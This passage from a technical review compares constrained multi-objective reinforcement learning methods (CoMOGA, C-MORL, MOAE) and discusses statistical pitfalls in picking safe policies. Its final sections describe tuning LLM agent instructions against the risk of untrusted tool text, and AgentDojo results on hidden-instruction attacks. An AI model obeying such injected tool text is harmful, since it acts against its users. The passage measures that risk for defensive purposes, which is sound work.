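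The main measure in both papers is *hypervolume*, the size of the region between the front and a poor reference point. Kim and colleagues tested CoMOGA on six constrained tasks with five seeds. Two- and four-legged robots had to follow speed commands and save energy while meeting limits on balance, body height and the timing of their steps. In the other four tasks, from Safety Gymnasium, one or two robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The baselines were LP3, PD-MORL, CAPQL and CAGrad, with Lagrange multipliers or a similar method to enforce the constraints.

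CoMOGA met every constraint and had the highest hypervolume on all six tasks, although CAGrad came close on one. LP3 and PD-MORL each broke a constraint on at least one task. When Kim and colleagues replaced CoMOGA's constraint handling with Lagrange multipliers on the legged robots, costs became unstable. When they instead replaced its treatment of the objectives with a weighted sum, the constraints still held but the hypervolume fell. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on only three of six tasks without constraints.

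### Filling gaps in the front

*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses constraints to move along the front. Its method, C-MORL, first trains a few policies, each with fixed weights on the objectives. It then selects the policies with the largest crowding distance and extends the front from each in several directions, maximising a different objective in each direction. Every other objective must keep at least a fraction β of its value from the previous step.

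With β = 0.9, an objective could fall to 35% of its original value over ten steps, which lets the method reach distant parts of the front. The rule would need to change for safety, however. If the objective is the share of safe episodes and a policy starts at 95%, a single step could lower that share to 85.5%, raising the violation probability from 5% to 14.5%.

Liu and colleagues compared C-MORL with six other methods on ten tasks with up to nine objectives. It had the highest average hypervolume on all ten. The results for the seven tasks with continuous actions were (each row has its own scale):

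| Task and number of objectives | C-MORL | Best other method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | 1.39 ± 0.01 | 1.26 ± 0.01 | 10% |
| Hopper, 3 | 2.29 ± 0.01 | 1.94 ± 0.05 | 18% |
| Ant, 2 | 3.13 ± 0.20 | 3.10 ± 0.25 | 1% |
| Ant, 3 | 4.09 ± 0.13 | 3.82 ± 0.43 | 7% |
| Humanoid, 2 | 3.43 ± 0.06 | 3.30 ± 0.05 | 4% |
| Building heating, 3 | 1.15 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 15% |
| Building heating, 9 | 7.93 ± 0.07 | 7.28 ± 0.57 | 9% |

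Liu and colleagues claim improvements of up to 35%, but that figure matches the comparison with GPI-LS on the three-objective Hopper task, where another method, MORL/D, outperformed GPI-LS. Choosing policies by crowding distance instead of at random raised the hypervolume on the three-objective Ant task from 3.91 to 4.10, but with three runs and standard deviations of 0.31 and 0.14, the difference could be due to chance.

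CoMOGA limits expected discounted costs, and C-MORL limits how far the expected returns on the other objectives may fall, so neither uses probabilistic constraints. Both could use the indicator cost described earlier, but they would then have as few violations to learn from as any other policy gradient method.

Hypervolume is also a poor guide for a designer with a particular ε. If the reference point is a return of zero and a violation probability of 10%, a policy that earns 10 and violates the limit in 5% of episodes covers an area of 10 × 5 = 50, and one that earns 5 and never violates it covers 5 × 10 = 50. At ε = 5%, both are acceptable, but the first earns twice as much. C-MORL's rule for choosing a policy after training has a related flaw. It picks the policy with the highest weighted sum, so it would never choose C even if the set contained it. The designer should instead choose a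 policy by applying ε directly.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

The more candidates a search returns, the more likely it is that the one with the best test results was simply lucky. Suppose ε = 5% and an engineer tests 50 policies on 100 episodes each. Every policy truly violates the limit in 6% of episodes, so none complies. Any one of them has a 5.7% chance of showing two violations or fewer. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is

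1 − (1 − 0.057)⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

The engineer would probably choose a policy with a measured violation rate of 2% or less, although its true rate is 6%. The stricter test from earlier, which allows one violation in 100 episodes, doesn't prevent this. Each policy has only a 1.5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is 53%.

The chosen policy therefore needs fresh tests. If the engineer runs it for 1,000 new episodes and allows at most 38 violations, a policy with p = 6% passes only about 0.1% of the time. If the policy fails and she tests another candidate, the overall chance of a wrong approval grows with each attempt. She should fix the maximum number of attempts in advance and make each test stricter the more attempts she allows.

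She could instead correct the original tests for all 50 comparisons by lowering the allowed chance of a wrong approval in each one from 5% to 0.1%. With 1,000 episodes per policy, the permitted number of violations then falls from 38 to 29. On the example frontier, a policy with p = 2.9% earns about 1.0 less than one with p = 3.8%. A fresh test of one policy avoids most of that loss and adds only 1,000 episodes to the 50,000 already used.

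Luck also affects the search itself. Suppose one policy earns 12 with p = 10% and another earns 11 with p = 5%, so neither dominates the other. If the search measures their returns accurately but runs each for only 20 episodes, the riskier policy shows no more violations than the safer one 39% of the time. It then appears to dominate the safer policy, and the search may discard the only one that complies. A candidate with a lucky score can survive for many generations because few others can match it. Rerunning the survivors in each generation and pooling the results would gradually correct this.

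### Evolving an agent for each query

*MOAE* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies a Pareto search to large language model agents that use tools such as search engines to complete a task. The model stays fixed, and the search changes a short set of written instructions for planning, using tools, checking results and stopping. It scores each complete run on three objectives: how well the agent did the task, the quality of its steps, and a safety risk. The risk score depends on whether untrusted text from a tool influenced the agent's actions, plans or answer.

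For each query, MOAE starts with one rollout under the default instructions. It then takes the best earlier candidate on each objective and asks a language model to write new instructions, based on feedback about that candidate's weaknesses. Each new candidate gets one rollout. MOAE runs two generations of three candidates, so each query takes seven rollouts in total. It rejects candidates that did worse than the first rollout on the task or on safety, then picks the one that did best on steps, using safety and task performance to break ties.

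Jiang and colleagues tested MOAE on 180 travel-planning requests with three language models. They compared it with running the default instructions seven times and with an evolutionary search that used an equally weighted sum of the three objectives. The table gives the task score, where higher is better, and the safety risk, where lower is better:

| Method | Qwen3: task; risk | Gemma 4: task; risk | DeepSeek V4: task; risk |
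|---|---|---|---|
| One default rollout | 0.493; 0.533 | 0.748; 0.304 | 0.631; 0.275 |
| Best of seven | 0.557; 0.369 | 0.816; 0.280 | 0.705; 0.244 |
| Weighted sum | 0.546; 0.391 | 0.792; 0.207 | 0.643; 0.280 |
| MOAE | 0.585; 0.400 | 0.844; 0.208 | 0.726; 0.179 |
| MOAE, safest candidate | 0.497; 0.129 | 0.650; 0.063 | 0.538; 0.022 |

MOAE achieved a higher task score than the weighted sum with every model, but its risk was clearly lower only with DeepSeek. Always choosing the safest candidate reduced risk much further, but with Gemma and DeepSeek it also lowered the task score below that of a single default rollout. The searches used roughly seven times as many tokens as one rollout.

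On AgentDojo, a benchmark where attackers hide instructions in the text that tools return, attacks on Qwen3 succeeded in 9.4% of cases with one default rollout, 7.8% with the best of seven rollouts and none with MOAE. The test had 64 cases, so the true rate with MOAE could be as high as 4.6% at 95% confidence.

One rollout per candidate is also far too few to estimate a violation probability. Instructions that let an attack succeed 30% of the time have a 70% chance of producing a clean rollout. The small sample matters less if MOAE returns the result of a rollout it has already scored, because an accurate score then describes what the user gets. It would matter if someone reused the winning instructions for later queries. If the agent acts on real accounts during the search, all seven rollouts have consequences, including the six that MOAE rejects. If each rollout had an independent 5% risk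 of harm, the risk per query would be about 30%.
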